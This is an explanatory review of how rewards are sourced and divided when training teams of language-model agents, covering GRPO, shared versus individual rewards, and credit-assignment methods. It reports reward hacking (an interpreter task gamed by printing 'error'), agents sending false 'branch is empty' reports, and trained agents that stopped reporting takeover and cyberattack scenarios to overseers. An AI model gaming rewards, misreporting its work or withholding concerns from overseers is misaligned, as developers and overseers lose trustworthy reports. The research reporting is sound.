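# Reward sources in multi-agent language model training and evaluation

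## What a reward is and who can supply it when several models interact

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, something gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and training adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reinforcement learning after a model has learned to write from a large amount of text.

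Developers now also train groups of models this way. The members of a group may split a job between them, debate an answer, grade one another's work or compete in a game. Each member is an agent, meaning a language model that acts over several steps with its own tools, messages and context (the text available to it). It is usually clear whose behaviour a reward describes when there is only one model, but in a group the developer has to decide whether the reward applies to the team or to a single member. The members can also assign rewards themselves.

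### How a reward changes a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the idea of a reward with a thermostat that must hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat earns a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. After many trials it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold because doing so earned more reward, even though nobody programmed that rule. The rule it follows at any given moment, good or bad, is its policy.

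A language model's policy is the model itself. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute those probabilities. A rollout is one complete recorded attempt at a task. It may be a single reply or, for an agent, hours of searches, program runs and messages. In the simplest arrangement, the model receives one reward at the end of the rollout for everything it wrote.

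A raw reward is a poor guide to how a model should change. If a problem is so easy that every attempt earns 1, the reward does not show which attempt was better. Training methods therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of what the model normally earns on that problem, to get the advantage. Training makes a rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the change is larger the further the advantage is from zero. Many methods stop adjusting an output once its probability has moved a set fraction in the wanted direction because, as Lambert explains, very large updates can damage the model.

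The baseline has to come from somewhere. An older method trained a second model, about as large as the first, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics, replaced that second model with plain averaging. Its method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, has the model attempt the same question several times and compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

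Suppose a model makes four attempts at one problem and an answer key gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in the first and fourth attempts gets +1, including those in any mistake the model later corrected. If only one attempt succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The success then gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the rewards provide no training signal.

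*DeepSeekMath* also tried process rewards, which score the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. A separate scoring model rated each reasoning step, and a token's advantage was the sum of the normalised ratings from the token's step onwards. This provides more feedback for training but relies on the scoring model to rate the steps accurately.

### What changes when there are several agents

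In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four agents on a deliberately simple task. Each agent receives one private number, and the team succeeds if any agent submits the full list in ascending order. Agents cannot see each other's reasoning and learn only from the messages that teammates choose to send and they choose to read. A submitted list can be wrong because one agent never sent its number, because a teammate did not read the message, or because the submitting agent counted a repeated message twice or did not wait for everyone. The answer key returns the same score of 0 in every case. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent, message or step contributed to such an outcome.

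Credit is harder to assign when agents have different roles and work for a long time. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a small company, in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, such as a data engineer, and the group works for as long as five hours. The agents share one policy and differ only in their contexts, which include the role description, the messages received and the files read. An update based on the data engineer's actions therefore changes the CEO too. In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) identify delay as a separate difficulty, because a reward that comes only at the end leaves it unclear which earlier messages or inferences helped.

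Researchers usually model such teams as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls the typical formalization for training all agents together. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines the model. The world has a state that each agent may see only in part. Each agent gets its own observations and must choose its actions from its own history alone. The agents' joint actions determine the next state and one reward, with some element of chance. The aim is to find a set of policies, one per agent, that maximizes the expected total reward.

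The translation to language models is fairly direct. In Jha and colleagues' version, the state holds each agent's private part of the task, history, waiting messages and remaining token allowance, and an action is any text the agent writes, including messages. Chen and colleagues split the state into a part the system can access and a part only the user knows. They compute the reward from the accessible part, so a team could earn the highest possible reward and still miss what the user had in mind.

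Bernstein and colleagues also proved that planning for separate agents is much harder than planning for one. Even with two agents, no method can find the best joint plan in every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. With three or more agents, this holds even when their combined observations fully reveal the state. Training may therefore improve a team, but it should not be expected to find the best possible one.

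The model is also limited to a fixed set of agents and a single reward. Many current systems have an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, starts other agents as it sees fit and merges their results, so the set of agents can change. When agents receive different rewards, the right description is a Markov game, in which their interests may coincide, conflict or partly do both.

### Source, division and use

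Three things about a reward can vary independently: what produces the number, how the developer divides it among the agents, and whether the developer uses it to train them or only to measure them. People often conflate these when they argue about rewards.

The reward source is whatever produces the numerical reward. It may be a fixed check, such as an answer key or a set of software tests, which makes the reward verifiable. It may also be a judge (a language model that scores or compares outputs), another agent, or the rules of a game.

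How a reward is divided among agents can matter a great deal even when its source stays the same. In the number-sorting task, Jha and colleagues kept the answer check and changed only the division. Teams succeeded 93% of the time when every agent received the same shared reward, but 13% of the time when each agent was rewarded only if its own submitted list was correct. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) reports a similar effect in a two-player cooking game. The chefs cooperated when both received credit for an intermediate step, but when only the chef who performed the step received it, the score fell by about 65 points, to 0.4. Rewards can also be divided more finely, as with the counterfactual credit that *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026) computes by withholding one speaker's message and seeing how the result changes.

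How rewards are divided among agents does not always matter, though. In a second task, Jha and colleagues had agents search a maze of rooms for an exit that any one of them could find alone. Individual rewards did about as well as shared ones in this task, since a teammate's report helped each agent earn its own reward.

The same number can also serve only as a measurement. *TeamGym* (2026) scores teams of existing models, including GPT-5.5, by how often the team succeeds, and varies conditions such as the maximum message length. The largest gains came from raising that limit from 32 to 128 tokens. The score is not used to update the models' weights, so an error in it misleads people who read the results but does not affect the models' behaviour, as an error in a training reward would.

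### The sources on offer, and how they go wrong

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, May 2026) sorts the rewards in use into eight families.

| Family | What earns the reward | Where the number comes from | Main way it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared team | The team's final result | A check or known answer | Some agents contribute little |
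| Individual | Each agent's own result | A check on that agent | Agents favour easy subtasks |
| Role-specific | Doing one's role well | A scoring guide for the role | Guides that do not fit together |
| Process | Intermediate steps | A trained scoring model or rule of thumb | Padding with extra steps |
| Tool use | Calls to search, code and other tools | Whether the call worked | Needless calls |
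| Debate or verifier | Messages and arguments | A judge or the debate's outcome | Agents and judge drift together |
| Orchestration | Splitting and scheduling the work | System measures such as speed | Agents started for show |
| Hybrid | A weighted mix of the above | Several sources | One term drowns the others |

The list is a good guide to practice, but it mixes where a reward comes from with how it is divided among the agents. Shared and individual rewards can come from the same answer key, as they did in the sorting task. The list also has no separate row for two other sources. Some methods base the reward on the agents' discussion with one another, which Zhang places close to the process, debate and hybrid families. Others base it on winning and losing, as when a model trains by self-play against copies or earlier versions of itself.

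Most practical systems combine several reward families. Zhang calls the hybrid "the default in practice", referring to larger, more practical projects such as Moonshot's Kimi, whose orchestrator earns temporary bonuses on top of the task result. Hybrids are less dominant in the survey's whole collection. Of the 84 works, 51 have a recorded reward family, and 15 of those are hybrids, the largest group but under a third. In all the hybrids Zhang reviewed, people set the reward weights by hand.

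*Avalon-M1* combines several reward sources. Zarov and colleagues describe it as training on one collective reward, and every agent does get the same advantage from the team's total. But that total came from 147 training environments. Some based the reward on software tests, others on trading returns or game points, and where a task needed a scoring guide, another company's language model did the grading. The developers also subtracted penalties for malformed or failed tool calls and for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed.

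Any of these sources can reward the wrong thing. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure. One of the *Avalon-M1* tasks was to build an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An interpreter that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended with exactly that score. The reward came from a fixed check rather than a judge that could be flattered. Zarov and colleagues had to repair their environments throughout the run. Adding more terms to the reward may not help, since each gives the agents something else to exploit, and Zhang notes that in a typical mix only the task result is grounded in truth.

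### When the division works against the team

A group adds a problem that a single model does not have, and economists have a standard illustration of it in the public goods game. Four players each hold one unit of money. They may keep it or put it in a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among all four, whether or not they gave. A unit in the pot thus becomes 1.6 units, of which 0.4 comes back to the giver. These are one player's earnings:

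| | The other three give | The other three keep |
|---|---|---|
| **This player gives** | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| **This player keeps** | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Keeping the unit yields 0.6 more in either column. But if all four players keep theirs, each ends with 1.0 instead of the 1.6 they would get if all contributed. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by holding back, although all would gain if all cooperated. A player who keeps a unit and still collects a share of the pot is free-riding. In a team of models, free-riding means receiving a share of the team's reward while contributing little.

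The sorting task with individual rewards has the same structure but is harsher, because an agent that sends its number helps only its teammates and gets nothing back. Over the course of training, Jha and colleagues saw more and more agents read their teammates' messages before sending anything, and many eventually stopped sending at all. A shared reward removes the incentive to withhold. If each player in the money game were paid according to the group's total, every unit given would raise that payment, and nobody would have a reason to keep one.

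GRPO with a shared reward does not remove free-riding. An agent that idles while its three teammates solve the problem gets the same positive advantage as they do on everything it writes. Idling earns the agent no extra reward, but this rollout does not discourage idling either. Training can correct this only by comparing many attempts, and only if teams with an idle member fail noticeably more often.

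Training on a shared reward also does not reliably make a model generous elsewhere. Zarov and colleagues used a public goods game only to measure *Avalon-M1* at intervals during its training. At training step 100, average contributions reached 81% of what the players held. They fell to 31% by step 150 and recovered to about half by the end. In a version where players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

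## The case for paying the whole team for a checked result

The simplest way to reward a team is to check its output and give every member the same score. If a team of four agents sorts a list correctly, each agent receives a reward of 1, including any that did nothing useful. This method has advantages over more elaborate schemes, even though it looks crude.

When an answer key or a set of software tests determines the team's reward, the reward measures something close to what the developer wants, and agents cannot raise it by impressing a judge. The developer also doesn't have to work out what each agent contributed. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that individual rewards need careful design for every role, and that badly matched ones can set agents against each other. With one joint reward, agents can specialise in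 whatever way gets the job done. They also have a reason to help each other, because an agent that sends a useful message shares the reward when that message helps the team succeed.

Training can work without anyone assigning credit within the team because it compares many teams on the same problem. Suppose eight teams try a problem, and the four that succeed get an advantage of +1 while the four that fail get −1. If agents announced their findings early in three of the successful teams and one of the failed ones, training reinforces that habit three times and discourages it once. For a habit that is equally common in both groups, such as greeting teammates, these effects cancel out.

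There is older evidence that a team reward alone can be enough. Zarov and colleagues cite research on the video game StarCraft in which agents trained only on a team reward did as well as agents trained with methods built specifically to divide credit. Language models are a harder case because a single reward may have to cover millions of tokens.

### Early versions with language models

In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained small models to improve one another's answers through debate. Each model answered a question alone, then read the other answers and revised its own over further turns. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another. The agents' rewards were close to shared, but not identical. A separately trained verifier model estimated the probability that each answer was correct. An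 agent earned the score of its current answer plus a weighted average of the scores of all agents' later answers, so it gained by leading its partners to the right answer.

Without this training, three agents' accuracy on GSM8K fell from 67.7% in the first turn of discussion to 64.0% in the third. Agents trained only on ANLI started at the same 67.7% and reached 72.0%. Park and colleagues found that the trained models scored about the same as before when they answered alone, which suggests that they had not simply become better at the questions. Fine-tuning a model to imitate the best tenth of 12,800 debate transcripts lowered its third-turn accuracy by 11 points.

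Park and colleagues give a reason for training the partners together. In their simplified two-turn game, offering a half-formed idea earns less at first than working alone but can lead to a better joint solution. Suppose working alone earns 0.6 per turn, offering an idea earns 0.4, and a joint solution earns 1 in the second turn. Offering an idea loses 0.2 at first and gains 0.4 later if the partner collaborates, so it is worthwhile only if the partner collaborates at least half the time. An agent trained with an unhelpful partner therefore learns not to help.

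Liu and colleagues used a joint reward to train pairs of models to write code. One model wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function, with no messages between them. On problems chosen because they can be split, an untrained pair passed 40.1% of the software tests. A trained pair passed 71.2%, or 75.0% when it could revise its code using error reports. A trained single model of roughly the same total size passed 66.7%. On a standard set of problems, many of which are too simple to divide, the trained pair beat the single model only when the pair had error reports, by 68.4% to 65.6%.

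In these experiments, Liu and colleagues rewarded well-formed code as well as test results, and gave a bonus when the main function used the helper properly, so they directly rewarded some of the cooperation they observed. In their writing tasks, the reward depended on text lengths, shared vocabulary and the number of transition words. A program can check all of these reliably, but a misleading summary could still score well.

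### A team with no assigned roles

Jha and colleagues tested whether a team could organise itself with much less help. Their agents are identical copies of one model, with no leader, turn order or assigned roles. An agent can send a message to one teammate or to all of them. It gets a notification when a message is waiting, but it can ignore the message and work alone. Sending messages earns no reward in itself. Each agent gets a random name in every attempt, so the team cannot learn a rule such as "agent 1 always collects the answers".

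The reward for every member is:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A successful team that uses half its token allowance receives a reward of 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, and one that uses all of it receives 0.75, still far more than the 0 for a failure. The token penalty therefore discourages pointless messages without making it worthwhile to give up a correct answer to save tokens.

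Failed teams receive no token penalty. At the start of training, about 3% of teams solved the number-sorting task. If every attempt had a 3% chance of success, about 78% of the groups of eight would contain no successful team. If failed teams were also penalized for tokens, rewards within such a group would differ only by how much each team had written. The team that gave up soonest would get the highest advantage, so the model would mostly learn to give up early.

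Jha and colleagues also had to turn four agents' results into one number, and they chose the team's best result. The table compares this with the sum and the average, leaving out the token charge.

| Agents with a correct answer | Best result | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Summing the agents' scores rewards a team merely for being large. Eight agents that all find the same answer score twice as much as four, though the user gets one answer either way. Averaging the scores rewards each agent for being right itself, so Jha and colleagues expect it to make agents solve the problem separately and then argue their way to agreement. If the team is scored on its best result, an extra agent is worth having only if it helps the team succeed.

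When every team has four members, the sum is always four times the average, and GRPO removes that factor when it divides by the standard deviation. The choice in these experiments was therefore between the best result and a count of correct agents. Jha and colleagues argue for their choice but did not train a comparison team on either alternative. A drawback of using the best result is that a team can earn full reward when three of its four answers are wrong. That is fine if a checker can pick out the right one, but a user without an answer key would have to choose among the four.

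### Learning to share, and learning to stay silent

For the number-sorting task, where no agent can succeed without its teammates, Jha and colleagues used a model with 0.6 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. It solved 1.6% of new problems before training. After 200 updates the results on new problems were:

| Training method | Success with four agents |
|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 93% |
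| Imitation of successful teams | 35% |
| Individual reward | 13% |

The imitation method trained the model on everything its successful teams wrote. It had as many attempts to learn from as the other methods, so lack of experience does not explain the gap. But a successful team may have sent redundant messages, and imitation trains the model to send those too. Under imitation, the model also learns nothing from failed teams, whereas the shared reward makes their behaviour less likely.

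At the start of training under the shared reward, about half the teams had a member that never sent its number. Later, the agents began to broadcast their numbers to everyone, often several times, and by the end about 80% of teams used exactly one broadcast per agent. Jha and colleagues found that training favoured this routine because the few teams that used it early on succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that held conversations about the same problem. Most of the remaining failures came from agents that had received every number but copied one down wrongly.

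Agents rewarded individually increasingly stopped sending messages. Late in training, agents that sent none submitted a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent some. The silent agents' teams had a success rate about 6 percentage points lower, but the individual reward did not account for this. It compared each agent with all the others working on the problem, including its own teammates, so it reinforced silence whenever a silent agent got the answer.

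The agents do not seem to have reasoned their way to silence. The silent ones mentioned reward or credit in about 1% of their turns, and in nearly half they were still planning to send their number. Often a teammate's message had arrived while an agent was thinking, and the agent turned to its inbox and never replied. All conditions used the same prompt, which described a reward shared by the whole team, so the instructions gave the agents no reason to hold anything back. A developer who read only the prompt and the agents' reasoning could easily have missed what the reward was training the agents to do.

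The routine learned under the shared reward also worked in somewhat larger teams. With eight agents, teams still solved more than half of the problems, over twenty times as many as the imitation-trained teams did. With twelve they solved roughly a fifth, and with sixteen every method did poorly. Small errors do more damage at that size. If each number reaches a given agent 90% of the time, that agent will have all three missing numbers in 73% of four-agent teams, but all fifteen in only 21% of sixteen-agent teams.

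### When individual rewards are good enough

Jha and colleagues used the maze task to study a case where any agent can succeed alone. The maze branches three ways at each junction and has 27 dead-end rooms, one of which is the exit. A full search can take 780 moves, more than an agent can usually make. Agents can save effort by telling each other which branch they are taking and which branches they have finished.

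Communication helped teams with a shared reward, which found the exit 90% of the time with messages and 70% without. Individually rewarded teams that could send messages did just as well, at 91%, because teammates' reports helped each agent earn its own reward.

That explains why agents read messages, but it is less clear why they kept sending them. The attempt ended as soon as one agent reached the exit, and only that agent earned the individual reward. A sender whose report guided a teammate to the exit first would have lost the reward. One likely reason is that the agents had learned to share before reinforcement learning began. Jha and colleagues had fine-tuned them on scripted searches in which every explorer announced its branch and reported dead ends. After that, teams solved 85% of the mazes, and training with either reward added only about 5 points. The maze result is good evidence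 that individual rewards can preserve useful communication when agents' interests do not clash, but much weaker evidence that they would create it.

The scripted examples mattered for the shared reward too. Without them, shared-reward teams solved only 13.5% of the mazes. Four copies of a model trained to work alone solved 15.1%, with a maze counted as solved if any copy found the exit. Reinforcement learning improved the searching of agents that already had the skill, but 200 updates did little to teach it from scratch.

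With the examples, the team beat four solo-trained copies by 9 points, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six agents, the team's lead was 7 points and was significant after correction. With eight agents, the lead nearly disappeared, because at least one of many independent agents is likely to succeed. If each agent has a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87% with four independent agents and 98% with eight.

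Agents in the maze also sometimes reported that a branch was empty when they had not searched all of it. Training with the shared reward barely reduced the problem, with the share of teams affected by any false report falling from 12% to 10%. In about a third of failed teams, some agent had read a false report about the branch containing the exit. When a team succeeds despite a false report, the agent that sent it gets the same positive advantage as everyone else.

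### How far the small experiments go

These results come from two tasks and two small models, the larger with 1.7 billion weights. Jha and colleagues ran training only once per condition and tested each trained model six times, so their error bars reflect variation between tests but not between training runs. Variation in training is unlikely to explain the 80-point gap in the sorting task, but the differences of a few points in the maze could change with another training run.

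The sorting result has at least held up in a rerun. In November 2026, the software company Hugging Face published *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial by Ben Burtenshaw and Kashif Rasul with an example that takes about five hours and $50 to run. Oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reports that four copies of the same 0.6-billion-weight model improved from 6.6% to 82.3% success in 75 updates, while each team wrote 37% fewer tokens. The trained team also solved 26 of 32 new problems. A second run, with Hugging Face's own training library, reached 60.9% success on new problems after 50 updates.

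oaoage also reports that an untrained team with eight attempts at each problem solved 37.5% of them and used about 103,000 tokens per problem. The trained team needed one attempt and about 8,000 tokens. This is a strong argument for training a team instead of repeatedly running an untrained one, though it does not tell us whether another reward would have worked as well. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026) that later posts will turn to tasks that one agent can do alone and compare teams with single agents on equal budgets.

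### A shared reward for a small company

Zarov and colleagues tried the idea with their model Avalon-M1-Mini, which has 120 billion weights, two hundred times as many as the sorting model. The "CEO" agent and its specialists share files, post in channels and can read a full record of what any teammate has done, so they have many more ways to coordinate than the agents in the sorting task.

The team's reward is the sum of everything its agents earn before time runs out. If a programmer's work earns 0.5 and a tester's earns 0.2, the total is 0.7. Training compares this total with the totals from other attempts at the same task, and the programmer, tester and CEO all get the same advantage. A sum makes more sense here than it would in the sorting task, since different agents may complete different parts of a long job.

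The time limit gives agents a reason to work in parallel. Without it, one agent that eventually reached the same score would receive the same reward as a fast team. Zarov and colleagues began with a limit of two hours and raised it to just over five. They also deducted a fixed amount for each specialist place left unfilled, so a team that was allowed eight specialists and hired five would lose three times that amount. This gave the model a reason to hire even when the extra agents were useless, so the size of its teams is poor evidence that large teams work better. Jha and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding only the team's best result.

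Once hired, the agents organized their work in ways that the reward did not specify. In software projects, the CEO appointed lead engineers more often, raising their share of hires from about 1% to 11%. Other specialists read the lead's work record 15 times as often as they read one another's. The lead was usually the main builder and spent little time managing. The share of plans that divided a program into separate components fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with one main builder supported by testers and reviewers rose from 22% to 49%. Agents also checked each other's work more often, and the share of teams that held at least one review rose from 40% to 67%.

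Performance improved after these changes, though Zarov and colleagues do not show that the changes caused the improvement. Average scores across single agents and teams rose from 46.3% to 51.8% on 16 tests not used in training. At the end of training, teams of up to eight specialists beat a single copy of the model on 12 of the 16 tests and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16. They did especially well on difficult mathematical proofs, where the score rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. On a test of command-line work, the team scored 41.6%, below the single agent's 48.3%.

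Much of the team's advantage came from writing more tokens. When Zarov and colleagues made a single agent keep going until it had written as many tokens as the eight-hire team, it recovered about four fifths of the gain on the tests where the team had been ahead. Eight independent copies of the agent, with another copy choosing the best answer, came within a point of the team on average. The team had a clearer advantage in speed, taking about a third as long as the single agent that wrote the same number of tokens and a little over half as long as the independent copies.

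None of this isolates the effect of the shared reward. Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power to train a separate single-agent model on the same tasks, so nobody knows how well it would have done. Some indirect evidence suggests that training helped the agents work together. Two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, did worse in the same company structure than alone. But they had not been trained to use its tools, which may fully explain the difference.

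A reward for the task result can also leave out things people care about. Zarov and colleagues tested the agents in staged situations where they could seize control from a human committee or join a cyberattack. The agents kept refusing to do either, but during training they became much less likely to tell anyone. At training step 50, every team in the takeover test reported a concern to an independent inspector. From step 100 onwards, no more than 7% reported a concern or petitioned the committee. Reports of the planned cyberattack fell from 77% of runs to none. In a third test, about a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then largely recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because the agents were not rewarded for contacting outsiders, but they have not tested this.

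The shared signal also gets weaker as teams grow, because each agent's actions account for a smaller part of the result. Zarov and colleagues dealt with this by using a lot of data, starting with 200 groups of attempts per update and eventually reaching as many as 900. That was enough for nine agents, but they are unsure whether it would work for hundreds.

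## The case for paying each agent for its contribution

When a team succeeds, a shared reward goes even to members that did nothing or made the job harder. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) found pairs of models in which one partner answered mathematics questions better alone than with the other's advice. Many researchers therefore want to reward each agent for the difference it makes to the team. The individual reward that failed in the sorting task was different because it depended only on an agent's own answer.

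Idle and harmful agents are common in at least one kind of team. In *Who Deserves the Reward?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that assigns web searches and calculations to worker agents. They hid each worker's output and checked whether the final answer changed. About 11% of workers had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5.5% had done the opposite. The remaining five sixths of workers made no difference to the score, although some may have been useful backups for each other.

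Idleness may have causes other than a shared reward. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports "lazy agents" in reasoning teams and traces them to how GRPO's training formula handles multi-turn conversations.

Long jobs make the problem worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software test on which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If such an attempt fails because of one bad tool call in turn 3, dozens of sound actions after it get the same penalty. A good message's effect is also harder to detect when many other things affect the result. By a simple calculation, if the message raises a team's chance of success from 50% to 70%, about 50 attempts with it and 50 without it are enough to distinguish its effect from luck. If it raises the chance only to 55%, it takes about 800 of each.

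### Three ways to divide one result

Researchers faced this problem long before language models. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Wolpert and Tumer (2001) with studying difference rewards:

difference reward = the team's reward − the reward the team would have received without this agent

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Convolution Communication* (2020) gives another version, in which the agent stays but takes a default action. Both versions require a separate simulation for every agent.

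*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) avoided those simulations with a method called COMA. It trains a critic, a model that predicts the team's reward from everything the agents see and do. Suppose the critic predicts 10 points if a game character attacks and 4 if it retreats, with its teammates' actions held fixed. If the character attacks half the time, its baseline is the average prediction, 7, so attacking earns an advantage of +3. This works when an agent has few possible actions, but a language model's action can be a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to list.

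A third approach, from cooperative game theory, uses the Shapley value, which is the average amount an agent adds to the team over every order in which the members could have joined. Suppose agent A succeeds 60% of the time alone, agent B 20% alone, and the two together 90%. A adds 0.6 if it joins first and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.65. B adds 0.2 if it joins first and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

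| Rule | A gets | B gets | Total | Other line-ups to test with 2 agents | With 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference reward | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2 | 8 |
| Shapley value | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 2 | 254 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the team's actual result. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) recommend them for teams of language models partly for this reason. Shapley values also give equal credit to agents that contribute equally and none to an agent that changes nothing, and they can give negative credit to an agent that lowers the team's score.

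The difference reward keeps each agent's interests in line with the team's. A's reward is the pair's success rate minus B's solo success rate, which A cannot affect, so A gains only when the team gains. Half of A's Shapley value, by contrast, depends on how well A does alone. If A changes how it works in a way that raises its solo success rate to 0.8 but lowers the pair's to 0.8, its Shapley value rises from 0.65 to 0.7 even though the team does worse, while its difference reward falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

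Shapley values and difference rewards also treat duplicated work differently. If two agents can each solve the task alone, each has a Shapley value of 0.5, but the difference reward gives both 0 because the team could have succeeded with only one of them. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent earns almost nothing by repeating a teammate's work. Under Shapley values, this is true of an agent that can only copy, but not of one that can solve the task alone. When every agent is essential, as in the sorting task, the difference reward equals the shared reward, because removing any one agent would have made a successful team fail.

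Leaving an agent out of a conversation also takes care, because its teammates have already replied to it. Yang and colleagues propose replaying the record up to the missing agent's first turn and having the remaining agents continue from there. They have not yet tested this in training.

### Rewarding a thinker for helping a solver

Li and colleagues built a cheaper version for two agents. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, works as follows:

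1. The pair attempts a problem several times (four, in the settings they report).
2. The Solver answers the same problem the same number of times without seeing the Thinker's reasoning.
3. The Thinker's credit for each attempt is the pair's reward minus the reward for one of the Solver's solo answers.
4. The method rescales the credit using running averages, squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and compares it with the credit for the other attempts at that problem.

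With rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Thinker gets +1 if the pair succeeds where the Solver alone fails, 0 if the results match, and −1 if the pair fails where the Solver alone succeeds. The Solver needs a different rule, because without the Solver there is no answer to score. Its reward combines the pair's result with its solo result, with more weight on the pair's result if the Thinker has helped in the past.

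Subtracting the solo result does not change what the Thinker learns on average, provided that the solo result does not depend on what the Thinker wrote. Training pushes each possible message up or down according to its reward. If every message's reward falls by the same amount b, the average change in the push is

Σ p(m) × b × ∇log p(m) = b × ∇Σ p(m) = b × ∇1 = 0

Here p(m) is the probability of message m and ∇ is the direction in which training moves the weights. The probabilities add to 1, so training cannot raise or lower all of them at once.

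Subtracting the Solver's solo result can still make training less noisy. Li and colleagues show that the ideal amount to subtract is roughly the pair's average reward, with more weight on attempts that would change the model more. Subtracting the solo result reduces noise if that result is closer to the ideal amount than zero is. This helps if the pair succeeds 90% of the time and the Solver alone 60%, but it can add noise if the pair usually fails where the Solver alone succeeds.

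This argument compares CCPO with a shared reward with nothing subtracted. But GRPO already subtracts the group's average reward, which is about 0.9 in this example and so a better baseline than the solo result. The Solver also wrote its solo answers without seeing any of the Thinker's messages, so those answers can't show which message was best. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect CCPO to beat GRPO with a shared reward. Any gain would have to come from other parts of the method, such as the rescaling or the Solver's blended reward, which Li and colleagues did not test separately.

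Their results are mixed. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers with a shared reward and then with CCPO, both trained with GRPO:

| Mathematics test | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.0 / 61.0 | 51.8 / 53.4 | 75.4 / 77.6 | 78.0 / 79.4 |
| AMC23 | 20.0 / 35.0 | 25.0 / 35.0 | 57.5 / 45.0 | 42.5 / 52.5 |
| Gaokao2023 | 43.9 / 41.6 | 38.7 / 39.5 | 57.7 / 59.7 | 58.7 / 57.4 |
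| MinervaMath | 13.6 / 14.7 | 16.5 / 20.2 | 24.6 / 26.1 | 26.8 / 27.9 |
| AIME25 | – | – | 13.3 / 10.0 | 13.3 / 6.7 |

CCPO did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons. The shared reward did better in both comparisons on AIME25, two on Gaokao2023 and one on AMC23. Most of the differences are small, and the largest are on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Each figure comes from a single run. CCPO also used the extra solo answers, and Li and colleagues did not give the shared-reward teams the same amount of computation. With another training method, GSPO, and the model OLMo 3 7B, the shared reward scored higher on MATH500, 87.0% to 84.4%.

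The trained Solvers made some use of the advice. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker at test time, accuracy on MATH500 fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three models they report.

Their second method, SEPO, assigns credit using the agents' own ratings instead of solo answers. A fixed check first scores the final answer +1 if it is right or −1 if it is wrong. Each agent then rates its own contribution and its partner's, and the method turns those ratings into shares that add up to 1. If the Thinker's share is 0.6 in one attempt and 0.5 on average, its bonus is 0.1. The method multiplies the bonus by 0.2, then adds the result to the reward for a right answer or subtracts it for a wrong one, so the Thinker receives 1.02 or −1.02.

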